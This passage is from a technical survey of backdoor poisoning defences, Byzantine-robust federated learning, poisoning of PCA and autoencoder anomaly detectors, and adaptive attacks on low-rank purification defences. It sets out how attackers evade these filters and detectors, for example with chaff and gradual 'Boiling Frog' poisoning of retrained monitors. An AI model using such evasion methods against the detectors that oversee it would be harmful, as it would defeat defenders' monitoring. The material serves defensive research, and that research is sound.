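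These are good results for a filter, but the method is poor at detecting whether an attack took place. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes samples from every class. If the defender assumes at most 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The false positive rate is therefore at least 7%, even when the filter finds all the poison. Losing 7% of the training data may be acceptable, but the method removes the same number of images from an unpoisoned dataset, so that number doesn't show whether an attack took place.

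### When clean variation is stronger than the poison

If the clean samples in the example are spread out to $(\pm3,\pm0.5)$, the squares add up to 72 along the first feature and still 42 along the second, so the top direction becomes (1, 0). Every clean sample then scores 9 and both poisoned samples score 0. The filter removes three clean samples, and the poisoned share rises from 20% to 29%.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this failure in practice. To plant a backdoor, they marked one pixel in truck images and labelled the images "deer". With 500 poisoned images, filtering with spectral signatures reduced attack success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, filtering reduced it only from 89.0% to 88.0%, and with 125, filtering raised it from 62.7% to 83.4%.

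Tran and colleagues had reported success with 250 images, including for the label "deer". Their marks also included larger shapes, and they describe consistent results only for runs in which the backdoor reached a success rate of about 90% before filtering. A weaker backdoor leaves a weaker signature, which makes the difference between the two papers less surprising.

SPECTRE addresses this by whitening the features using the mean and covariance of the clean samples alone. In the example, the clean samples have a standard deviation of 3 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. Dividing by these values moves the clean samples to $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and the poisoned ones to (0, 10), so the poisoned direction is now by far the strongest.

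The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so can't compute the covariance of the clean samples directly. Whitening with the covariance of all the samples wouldn't help, because every direction would then have a variance of exactly 1 and there would be no strongest direction to find. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which filtering never lowers the poisoned share, either without whitening or with whitening based on all the samples. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which is guaranteed to stay close to the true covariance when the clean data are Gaussian and a small share of the samples is corrupt.

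This estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $d$ features. The network has 4,096 features, so $d^2$ alone is nearly 17 million, while each class has only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto their $k$ strongest directions. If $k$ is too small, the projection can discard the poison's direction, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. With $k$ fixed at either 20 or 100, the method missed almost all the poison in at least one test. With $k$ chosen automatically, it removed at least 87% of the poison in every test. For each candidate value of $k$, SPECTRE runs the filter, whitens all the samples with the covariance of those the filter kept, and measures how far the full set then stands out on average. It chooses the value with the highest result, because poison stands out most when the filter has removed it from the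 samples that determine the covariance. Hayase and colleagues also tried to make the projection resistant to outliers, using a kind of robust PCA without a sparse part, but this did not help.

The last step scores the whitened samples $\tilde h_i$. Their squared length counts all directions equally, which drowns a weak signal in noise. Their projection onto the top direction alone misses poison that is spread over several directions. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

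$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{T}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^{T}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the squared length (divided by $k$), and a very large $\alpha$ gives the top direction alone. With the paper's choice of $\alpha=4$, the second feature in the example has a weight of 0.983 and the first 0.017. The poisoned samples score 98 and the clean ones 1.

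In tests, scoring images by the top direction alone left 118 of 500 poisoned images in the data for one attack, and scoring them by squared length left 22 of 62 for another. The compromise between the two scores left 0 for the first attack and 5 for the second. The table below shows how many poisoned images the method finds with each kind of whitening.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
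|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three different marks | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Correctly labelled images with a mark | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

SPECTRE also uses the scores to identify which label the attacker targeted. It chose correctly in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. It then removes samples only from that class, so with 250 poisoned images it discards about 125 clean ones, or 0.25% of the dataset. The user must still supply an estimate of the share of poisoned samples.

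### Separate subspaces instead of separate clusters

Both methods need the poisoned features to stand out in some direction, which in practice usually means that their mean differs from that of the clean features. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses attacks whose poisoned features overlap with the clean ones. Suppose the clean samples lie along a horizontal line and the poisoned ones along a vertical line, both centered at the origin. Both groups have a mean of zero and they overlap near the origin, but they are still easy to describe separately because each fills its own one-dimensional subspace.

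PiDAn relies on the observation that deep layers flatten the data. Its measure of curvature, which is zero for a perfectly flat set, falls from 0.22 for images of stop signs to 0.04 for their last-layer features. The features of one kind of object therefore lie close to a linear subspace. Poisoned samples lie close to a different subspace from clean ones, even under attacks that mix the two groups so thoroughly that a linear classifier given the true labels separates them with only 68% to 77% accuracy.

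PiDAn gives each sample a weight, chosen so that the weighted samples line up as closely as possible after projection. Samples from the same subspace receive similar weights. PiDAn then uses a statistical test to check whether a class contains two groups, and clustering to identify the poisoned one. It detected more than 90% of the infected classes and 95% of the poisoned samples on traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. These headline figures don't include a false positive rate, so they aren't enough to judge PiDAn as a detector.

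The two-subspace model is closer to robust PCA than spectral signatures are, since it fits most columns with a few patterns and treats the rest as exceptions. But the exceptions have a low-rank structure of their own, which PiDAn depends on to find them.

### The dispute over separability

Tran and colleagues suggested that spectral signatures make attacks harder, because attackers would have to prevent training from producing them. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker who controls only a few training samples, and not the training itself, could do this. It compared six known attacks with two new ones designed to keep poisoned and clean features close together. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the attacker's label, or 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

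| Defence | Poison removed, six known attacks | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE filtered the data, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded on 69% and 95% of marked test images. This shows that backdoor training doesn't always produce separation.

The evasion also had limits. Without any defence, the first adaptive attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack on which it was based, so making the attack harder to detect also made it less effective. Both adaptive attacks were much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images than with 150. A linear classifier given the true labels could still find some difference between the two groups, and Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could remove it completely.

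The defender's choice of network matters too. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, a later paper by much of the same group, tested the same two attacks on a network with 11.2 million parameters instead of about 270,000, and SPECTRE found 90% and 78% of the poison. The features separated much more clearly in the larger network, but SPECTRE was also allowed to discard 2.0% of the clean images instead of 0.5%. Its near-total failure in the first study was therefore partly due to the set-up, although a defender can't know in advance which network will reveal an unknown attack.

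*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that backdoors are impossible to detect in general without information about the structure of the training data. Suppose 250 of the bird photographs carry the logo of a photographer who photographs only birds. The network may learn to associate the logo with "bird", exactly as it would learn a trigger, even though nobody has attacked it. Every detector must therefore add an assumption, and Khaddaj et al. assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The spectral signatures method relies on a similar assumption, which the spread-out example above violates without any effort from the attacker.

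*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that recent attacks easily break the separation of features and looks for poisoned samples by their influence instead. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still use separability, but to recognise backdoored models rather than individual samples.

### Detection rates across attacks and datasets

Qi and colleagues propose a proactive method, confusion training, that doesn't rely on poisoned and clean features separating on their own. It continues training the suspect model on the dataset together with a small set of trusted images that have random wrong labels. These labels contradict the normal link between an object and its name, so the model stops predicting the correct labels of clean images. The trusted images contain no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's label remains. Any sample whose label the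 model still predicts is suspect. Confusion training uses no low-rank decomposition, but it is a useful comparison for methods that do.

The next table gives the share of poisoned samples detected, followed by the false positive rate. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign photographs. The patch attack adds a small mark, the blended attack lays a faint picture over the whole image, and the source-specific attack works only on images from one class.

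| Data and attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | – / 15.0% | – / 7.5% | – / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 91.8% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 25.3% / 4.4% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 1.1% / 4.5% | 77.8% / 2.0% | 96.0% / 2.8% |
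| CIFAR-10, adaptive blended | 51.6% / 4.4% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 96.2% / 3.5% |
| GTSRB, patch | 98.0% / 38.3% | 98.4% / 7.1% | 100% / 0.0% |
| GTSRB, source-specific | 98.7% / 25.3% | 0% / 5.5% | 98.5% / 2.4% |
| GTSRB, adaptive patch | 64.7% / 25.4% | 0% / 3.7% | 94.2% / 2.6% |
| GTSRB, adaptive blended | 43.4% / 17.9% | 0% / 3.5% | 98.3% / 1.6% |

SPECTRE is clearly better than spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it found none of the poison in three of these four attacks. Spectral signatures did better there only because it discarded between 18% and 38% of the clean images. The rows for the same attack on different datasets differ as much as the rows for different attacks, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another.

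Qi and colleagues used the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well, because low rates are harder to detect and more attractive to attackers. They also varied the rate from 0.1% to 10%. Confusion training detected nearly all the poisoned samples in most of these tests, but slightly fewer for the two adaptive attacks at 0.1%. The method normally uses 2,000 trusted images, and with only 250, its false positive rate sometimes exceeded 20%.

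Even with the best figures, these methods are better for filtering data than for raising alarms. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detection rate of 96.2% and a false positive rate of 3.5% mean that fewer than one in twelve flagged images is poisoned. But discarding all the flagged images removes only 3.5% of the clean ones, and models retrained after confusion training had an attack success rate below 5% in every test.

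### Updates from many participants

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their changes to the model. The server usually averages these updates, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that a single malicious participant can manipulate the average. If nine honest participants send (1, 0) and an attacker sends (1, 20), the average is (1, 2). Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send arbitrary updates.

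The server can arrange the updates as the columns of a table. Honest participants start from the same model and pursue the same goal, so to a first approximation their updates all point in one direction. This suggests the model

$$M=g\,v^{T}+C+N$$

where $g$ is the common update, $v$ holds each participant's share of it, $C$ is zero except in the columns of the attackers, and $N$ contains small differences. The low-rank part has rank one, the most favourable case for Outlier Pursuit, whose guarantee then covers corruption of up to 6.9% of the columns if there is no noise.

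Leaving the shares free creates a gap, however. Suppose one of ten participants sends $-g$, which would undo another's work. All ten columns are multiples of $g$, so the table still has rank one. Each column's entry in the unit-length list of shares has a size of 0.32, below the weight of 0.43 that Outlier Pursuit uses for one suspected attacker, and $C$ remains empty. The server can close this gap by fixing every share at 1. It then looks for the common update $g$ and the corruptions $C_j$ that minimise

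$$\sum_j\Big(\tfrac12\|u_j-g-C_j\|_2^2+\tau\|C_j\|_2\Big)$$

where $u_j$ is the update from participant $j$. For a given $g$, the best $C_j$ is zero if the update lies within a distance $\tau$ of $g$. Otherwise, $C_j$ absorbs everything beyond that distance. Substituting this solution leaves a penalty on the distance $r$ between $u_j$ and $g$, which equals $r^2/2$ up to $\tau$ and $\tau r-\tau^2/2$ beyond it.

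This penalty is the Huber loss from robust statistics, so results about Huber aggregation apply directly to this version of the rank-one plus column-sparse model. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that Huber aggregation is equivalent to centred clipping, a common rule that limits how far any update can be from the current estimate. Its error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

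A bounded error can still be large. In the example with nine honest updates, a threshold of $\tau=1$ gives (1, 0.11). This is much better than the average but still slightly wrong, because the attacker keeps pulling with a force of $\tau$ however far away his update is. Wang and colleagues derive the size of this bias. If all attackers push in the same direction and the honest updates lie equally far from their mean, the squared error is

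$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\times(\text{average squared distance of honest updates from their mean})$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share. The factor is 0.125 with 10% attackers and 0.75 with 30%. The bias also accumulates over the rounds of training.

Their alternative caps the penalty at $\tau^2/2$, so an update beyond the threshold has no further effect. In the decomposition, this replaces the sum of the column lengths of $C$ with a fixed penalty for each nonzero column. It gives exactly (1, 0) in the example, but the problem is no longer convex. In a demonstration with ten honest participants around (0, 0) and nine attackers around (10, 10), the Huber rule drifted away from the honest mean even when it started there, while the capped version converged towards it. Wang and colleagues report that their rule also outperformed competing rules in most tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small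 pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

Backdoor attackers in a federated system may send updates of ordinary size, so the server can also look for a shared direction among the updates. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, another version of the paper on whitening cited above, uses SPECTRE in this way to filter participants. Its main model learns continually from all participants, while a second "shadow" model starts afresh in each round and learns only from those who pass the filter. The shadow model stops training early, before it has had time to learn a backdoor from any attackers the filter missed. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that this prevents the shadow model from learning the backdoor.

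All these rules assume that honest participants send similar updates. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) states that geometric methods rely on malicious updates being far from honest ones, and that they fail when participants' data differ enough to make honest updates diverge. Suppose a keyboard app learns from ten phones. Seven owners type in English and send (1, 0). Two type in Welsh and send (1, 3), and an attacker also sends (1, 3). With a threshold of 1, the capped rule discards the Welsh speakers' updates along with the attacker's and returns (1, 0), although the honest average is (1, 0.67). With a threshold above 3, it keeps all ten updates and returns (1, 0.9), so the attacker has the same influence as anyone else. No threshold can separate the attacker from the Welsh speakers, because their updates are identical.

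The server could instead allow a second pattern in the low-rank part, so that each language has its own. But attackers can also use each additional pattern, and the guarantee for Outlier Pursuit covers fewer corrupted columns as the rank rises. People with rare data are the most likely to lose their influence on the model, and their updates often contain information that the model lacks.

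## Attacks on the data from which the normal pattern is learned

Removing poisoned samples from a classifier's training set protects the classifier, but an attacker can also poison the data from which a detector learns what is normal. Many detectors regularly relearn their low-rank pattern from recent measurements to keep up with changes in the system, so anyone who can influence those measurements can change what the detector later accepts.

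### How added variance turns the pattern

Suppose a detector measures the traffic on two network links every five minutes. Ordinary traffic has a standard deviation of 3 units on the first link and 1 on the second, and the two vary independently. The detector subtracts each link's average and keeps one component of ordinary PCA. That component is (1, 0), so the residual is the variation on the second link. The detector flags a measurement if its residual exceeds three standard deviations of the training residuals, which is 3 units. An attacker plans a flood that will raise traffic on both links 10 units above average. The residual would be 10, so the detector would catch it.

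In the week before, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. He adds $a$ units to both links in a random half of the intervals. The covariance matrix of the training data becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}9+a^2/4&a^2/4\\a^2/4&1+a^2/4\end{pmatrix}$$

and its strongest direction turns away from (1, 0) by an angle $\varphi$ with $\tan 2\varphi=a^2/16$. The flood points at 45°, so its residual shrinks to $10(\cos\varphi-\sin\varphi)$.

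| Chaff $a$ | Angle | Residual of the flood | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7° | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 22.5° | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 33° | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Chaff helps the attacker by turning the component towards the flood and by leaving more unexplained variation in the training data, which raises the threshold. With 4 units of chaff, the flood just escapes detection.

A detector could discard flagged measurements before it retrains. Chaff of 4 units would then fail, because it leaves a residual of 4 in a detector trained on clean data, above the threshold of 3. But the attacker can start with 2 units, which stay below the threshold. After the detector retrains on that week's data, 4 units leave a residual of only 2.6, and the threshold rises to 4.1. Ignoring ordinary fluctuations, the attacker can then add 4 units in the second week without being flagged.

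### Poisoning a network traffic detector

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this attack on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. Each week provided 2,016 measurements of 54 links. The detector kept four principal components and flagged measurements with large residuals. The attacker controlled one site and added extra traffic (chaff) along a single route for a week, then launched a denial-of-service flood on that route the next week.

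One kind of chaff was random, as in the two-link example. The other kind increased when traffic at the attacker's site was above average, and it raised the miss rate further. Chaff that follows existing traffic adds more variance for the same amount of chaff. If traffic and chaff have standard deviations of 3 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 4 when they move together but only 3.2 when they are independent.

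When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links on the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, an attacker who increased the traffic volume by 5% from week to week over three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), gradual poisoning needs much less added traffic but takes moderately longer. These percentages come from one network and may not hold for others.

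Rubinstein and colleagues also found that keeping more components doesn't protect the detector, because an added component can fit the chaff as easily as normal traffic. In the two-link example, a second component would reduce every residual to zero, including the flood's.

### ANTIDOTE

In 2009 Rubinstein's group proposed a defence called ANTIDOTE, which replaces both the PCA step and the threshold. It is a form of robust PCA, but it has no sparse part. It searches for the direction along which the projected data have the largest median absolute deviation (the median distance of the projected values from their median), whereas PCA uses the largest variance. It then repeats the search among the directions perpendicular to those already found.

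The thermometer readings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.41 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If the last reading becomes 20, the standard deviation rises to 8.26, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Because ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation to choose a direction, a few extreme values have little influence on its choice.

The original threshold assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution. ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, in which large residuals are more likely, and fits it with the median and the median absolute deviation. This makes it harder for chaff to raise the threshold.

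Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, report that replacing PCA with a more robust estimate makes the detector resilient to poisoning and significantly lowers its false positive rate under poisoning. However, they designed the chaff to mislead PCA. An attacker who knows about ANTIDOTE could spread smaller amounts of chaff over more intervals, because medians resist corruption only while it affects fewer than half of the values. The chaff in the two-link example is already at that limit.

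Splitting the traffic into $L+S$ would not be an easy alternative. Chaff on one route can end up in $L$, like any other repeated change. With four patterns, the guarantee for Outlier Pursuit covers at most three hours of chaff in a week (36 of 2,016 measurements), even if the traffic has no noise and the patterns are perfectly spread out.

### How far an attacker can turn a subspace

Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, analyse a much stronger attacker, who sees the whole data matrix $X$ and can change every entry, subject only to a limit $\eta$ on the total size of the change, $\|\Delta X\|_F\le\eta$. They measure the damage by the largest principal angle between the subspaces that PCA learns before and after the change. An angle of 90° means the new subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the entire old one.

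If PCA keeps $k$ components, the attacker can reach 90° once

$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}{\sqrt2}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the weakest singular value that PCA keeps and $\sigma_{k+1}$ the strongest that it drops. The attacker lowers $\sigma_k$ and raises $\sigma_{k+1}$ by $\eta/\sqrt2$ each until they change places. If the change must have rank one, as when he alters a single sample, he needs the full difference $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$.

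In the two-link example, such an attacker would reduce the variation on the first link from 3 to 2 and increase it on the second from 1 to 2. This requires changing each measurement by a typical length of 1.4. The random chaff with $a=4$ causes fluctuations of length 2.8 but turns the component by only 22.5°. The stronger attacker does better because he can see the traffic and remove some of it, whereas the sender of chaff can only add to it.

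The formula has a consequence for choosing the rank. Suppose the data have singular values of 100, 60, 55 and 10.

| Components kept | Gap to the next singular value | Budget for 90° | Budget as a share of $\|X\|_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 45 | 31.8 | 25% |

Keeping one or three components makes the subspace about eight or nine times as hard to turn as keeping two. A defender should therefore set the rank just before a large drop in the singular values, if the data have one, though many image collections don't. But a higher rank gives an attacker more directions in which a change leaves no residual, so a large drop isn't a sufficient reason to keep many components.

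The angle also doesn't measure how well a later attack evades detection. With two components, the attack that needs the smallest budget swaps the second and third patterns, which helps the attacker only if the later attack lies along the third. Hiding an attack in another direction perpendicular to the original subspace takes at least the same budget and often a larger one.

Random changes are much less harmful than the calculated attack. Li and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes of each size for small test matrices, and even the most damaging turned the subspace less than the calculated attack did. They also predicted the octane rating of gasoline from measurements at 401 wavelengths, reduced to four principal components. The quality of the predictions dropped sharply when the budget reached the value at which the formula allows the subspace to turn by 90°.

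### Autoencoders on a water treatment plant

Experiments on industrial control systems at first suggested that some detectors are much harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder without a sparse part on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector raised an alarm when the reconstruction error stayed above a threshold for a whole time window.

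The attacker knows the detector completely but controls only one sensor. He might, for example, report a low water level so that the controller overfills a tank. First, he feeds the detector false readings that move gradually towards those he plans to use in the attack. These readings must not raise an alarm, because the detector is retrained only on data it classifies as normal. The retrained detector must also not raise alarms on ordinary data.

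Poisoning the training data could not hide any of Kravchik and Shabtai's ten selected attacks at full size. After they made the attacks smaller, poisoning appeared to work for four. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of those four. The remaining attack had been below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and halving the threshold blocked it too. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical relationships between sensors, such as the one between inflow and water level, make it hard to train the detector to accept a false value without disturbing its other predictions.

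Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) came to a less reassuring conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven of the attacks and used two algorithms to generate the false readings. Interpolation moves the readings towards the attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. The back-gradient method works backwards through the training process to estimate how each change in the readings will affect the detector. The table shows how many attacks each algorithm hid.

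| Consecutive readings modelled together | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The two studies represented the attacks differently, which may explain much of the contrast. The earlier one used recorded attack values, some far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, a sensor reading reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. The later study applied the manipulations to stretches of ordinary data because the true readings during the recorded attacks were unavailable.

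Both studies used fixed recordings, but a real plant reacts to false readings. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore extended the work to a simulated chemical plant with 20 automatic controllers. The controllers reacted to the false readings, which changed other sensor values and could set off the detector. The false readings could also shut the plant down before the attack, and the same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began. The attacker needed two more models, one to predict how the other sensors would respond and one to predict shutdowns.

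None of these experiments compares autoencoders with PCA on the same data, so they don't establish that autoencoders resist poisoning better. The attacker in the plant also faced restrictions that don't depend on the type of detector, including the controllers' reactions and the physical links between sensors.

### What protection costs

In the water plant experiments, Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and that they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false positives. Modelling longer sequences of readings also helped, though it slightly lowered the detector's F1 score, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. A third option was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either one did. In a test on artificial signals, hiding a large attack took 8 poisoning samples against one detector,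 5 against the other and 62 against both together. But two detectors can also produce more false alarms than one.

A defender can make the learned pattern change more slowly by training on a longer period. If the two-link detector learns from four weeks of traffic instead of one, a single week of chaff with $a=4$ turns the component by only 12°. The flood then has a residual of 7.7, well above the threshold of 4.6. The attacker can still succeed by sending chaff for all four weeks, but this takes more chaff and gives the defender longer to notice it. However, the detector also takes longer to learn legitimate changes and may flag them until it does.

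Trusted reference data offer stronger protection. The defender collects measurements while the system is under close inspection, stores them where an attacker can't change them, and either trains only on them or uses them to check each new model. The inspection takes work, and the data can become outdated. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which a detector trained on the older dataset was useless on the newer one.

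Reference data also make it possible to limit drift. Limiting the total distance from the reference is safer than limiting the change from one week to the next, because an attacker can get around a weekly limit by taking many small steps. In the two-link example, a total limit of 15° would keep the flood detectable, with a residual of 7.1 against a threshold of 4.9. Kravchik and colleagues built a different kind of limit into their autoencoder. Its output always stayed between −1 and 1, while the training data lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With unlimited time, their algorithms could make the detector accept any attack that this range allowed.

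A new customer who sends bursts of traffic over both links would turn the component in the same way as chaff. Someone therefore has to investigate whenever the model reaches its limit, and until they finish, the defender must choose between an outdated model and one that may be poisoned. The choice of rank affects how often this happens. If the weakest component the detector keeps is only slightly stronger than the strongest one it drops, ordinary fluctuations can make them change places, and the limit will produce false alarms.

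## What happens when the attacker knows the decomposition

An attacker who can't influence the training data can still design each test input around the defender's decomposition. A defence that discards everything outside the main patterns works only if the harmful part of the attack lies outside them. Measurements of existing attacks suggest that it often does, but later tests show that an attacker who knows the defence can usually put the harmful part inside the main patterns.

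### The measured rank of perturbations

Two groups of researchers use "rank" in different senses, so their published measurements seem to contradict each other. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, call a well-known attack on graphs "high-rank". Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, conclude that perturbations of images are inherently low-rank.

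A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. Nettack alters a few edges and features so that a graph neural network mislabels one target node. Entezari and colleagues compared the matrix's singular values before and after the attack. The large values hardly changed. The differences were mainly among the small ones, which the group calls high-rank because they come late when the values are ordered from largest to smallest. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) reports the same result for a second attack, Metattack. However, Nettack's change to the edges has a very low rank in the usual sense. Edges at a single node occupy one row and one column of the matrix, so the matrix of changes has rank at most two, however many edges the attacker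 flips.

Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with two standard methods on several kinds of classifier and measured the relative change in each singular value of the image. About 70% of these changes were close to zero for ImageNet and about 80% for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They conclude that perturbations occupy a few dominant directions.

Similar singular values before and after an attack don't establish that the change has low rank. The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal has singular values 2 and 1. Rotating both of its columns by ten degrees leaves the singular values unchanged, but the difference between the two matrices has rank two, the maximum. Any small attack also changes large singular values by only a small percentage. A plain grey channel of 32 by 32 pixels with brightness 0.5 has a singular value of 16. An attack that moves every entry by 8/255 can shift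 it by at most about 1, or 6%, whatever the rank of the change.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. For a classifier with $C$ labels and $d$ input entries, let row $k$ of the matrix $J$ contain the slopes of the score for label $k$. If the classifier is approximately linear near the image, the shortest change that moves it from the correct label $y$ to label $k$ is

$$\delta=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=J_k-J_y$$

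where $m$ is the lead of label $y$ over label $k$. This change combines two rows of $J$, and each gradient step of an attack combines at most $C$ of them. On CIFAR-10, each step therefore lies in a space of at most 10 dimensions out of 3,072.

That space depends on $J$, though, which differs between images and can change during an attack, so it doesn't follow that the perturbations of a thousand images share one ten-dimensional space. The standard attack that caps each entry of the perturbation also uses only the signs of the gradient, and taking signs can move the perturbation out of the space. For example, (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (3, 1). Finally, a perturbation along a single direction in 3,072 dimensions can still have rank 32 when arranged as a table of pixels.

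All these measurements come from attacks designed without regard to rank. The limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't restrict the rank of the overall change. Brightening every pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale image by 8/255 is a change of rank one, while brightening some pixels and darkening others by the same amount in an irregular pattern usually gives rank 32. A uniform brightening rarely fools a classifier, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the PCA detector had already shown that adversarial examples can stay within the strongest components.

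Attackers can also use the sparse part. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Esmaeili and colleagues that splits an image into a low-rank background and a sparse foreground and perturbs only the foreground, which reduced the number of queries the attack needed. A clean image already has its irregular content in the foreground, so a large $S$ there would not look unusual.

### Rebuilding images from random pixels

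Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed *ME-Net*, a defence that deletes pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. One version looks for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that approximately matches the remaining pixels. This is matrix completion, which is related to robust PCA. It is easier because the positions of the missing entries are known and the other entries are treated as reliable, whereas robust PCA has to find the wrong entries. ME-Net has no sparse part and doesn't flag adversarial inputs; it only purifies the image before classification.

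ME-Net deletes some of an image's pixels and then rebuilds the image, but the deletion removes only part of an attack. In the ME-Net paper's tests against attackers without access to the model, between 80% and 100% of the pixels were kept. At 90%, about 2,765 of the 3,072 entries that a standard attack alters would survive. ME-Net relies on the rebuilding step to weaken what remains, and on a classifier trained on ten masked and rebuilt versions of every training image.

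To justify the low-rank assumption, Yang and colleagues counted how many singular values an image needs to reach 90% of its energy, the sum of its squared entries. The vast majority of CIFAR-10 images needed fewer than five. But 90% is a loose standard, because the part of the image left out is large enough to contain an attack. If the entries of an image have a typical size of 0.5, the image has a Euclidean length of 27.7, and the part with the remaining 10% of the energy has a length of 8.8, five times that of a standard attack.

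The rebuilding step has no usable gradient, so an attacker searching for a perturbation has to approximate one. Yang and colleagues tested such an attack on ME-Net using CIFAR-10, with 1,000 steps and changes of up to 8/255. ME-Net's accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 9.0% or less for three other defences that only preprocess the image. Combined with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, ME-Net reached 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

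Yang and colleagues then designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One started from the rebuilt image, and the other confined the perturbation to the image's strongest singular patterns. Without adversarial training, ME-Net's accuracy was 41.5% under the first attack and 64.9% under the second. With adversarial training, it was 62.5% and 74.7%. They took this as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, but both attacks reduced accuracy less than the general attack did. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the general attack instead, so the higher accuracies show only that these two attacks were weak.

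In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested ME-Net and twelve other defences. They worked mainly with a faster version of ME-Net that discards small singular values instead of minimising the nuclear norm. They reproduced the original attack and then improved it.

| Version of ME-Net | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the improved attack |
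|---|---|---|
| Singular value cut-off | 35% | 15% |
| Singular value cut-off with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm | 40.8% (as first published) | 13% |

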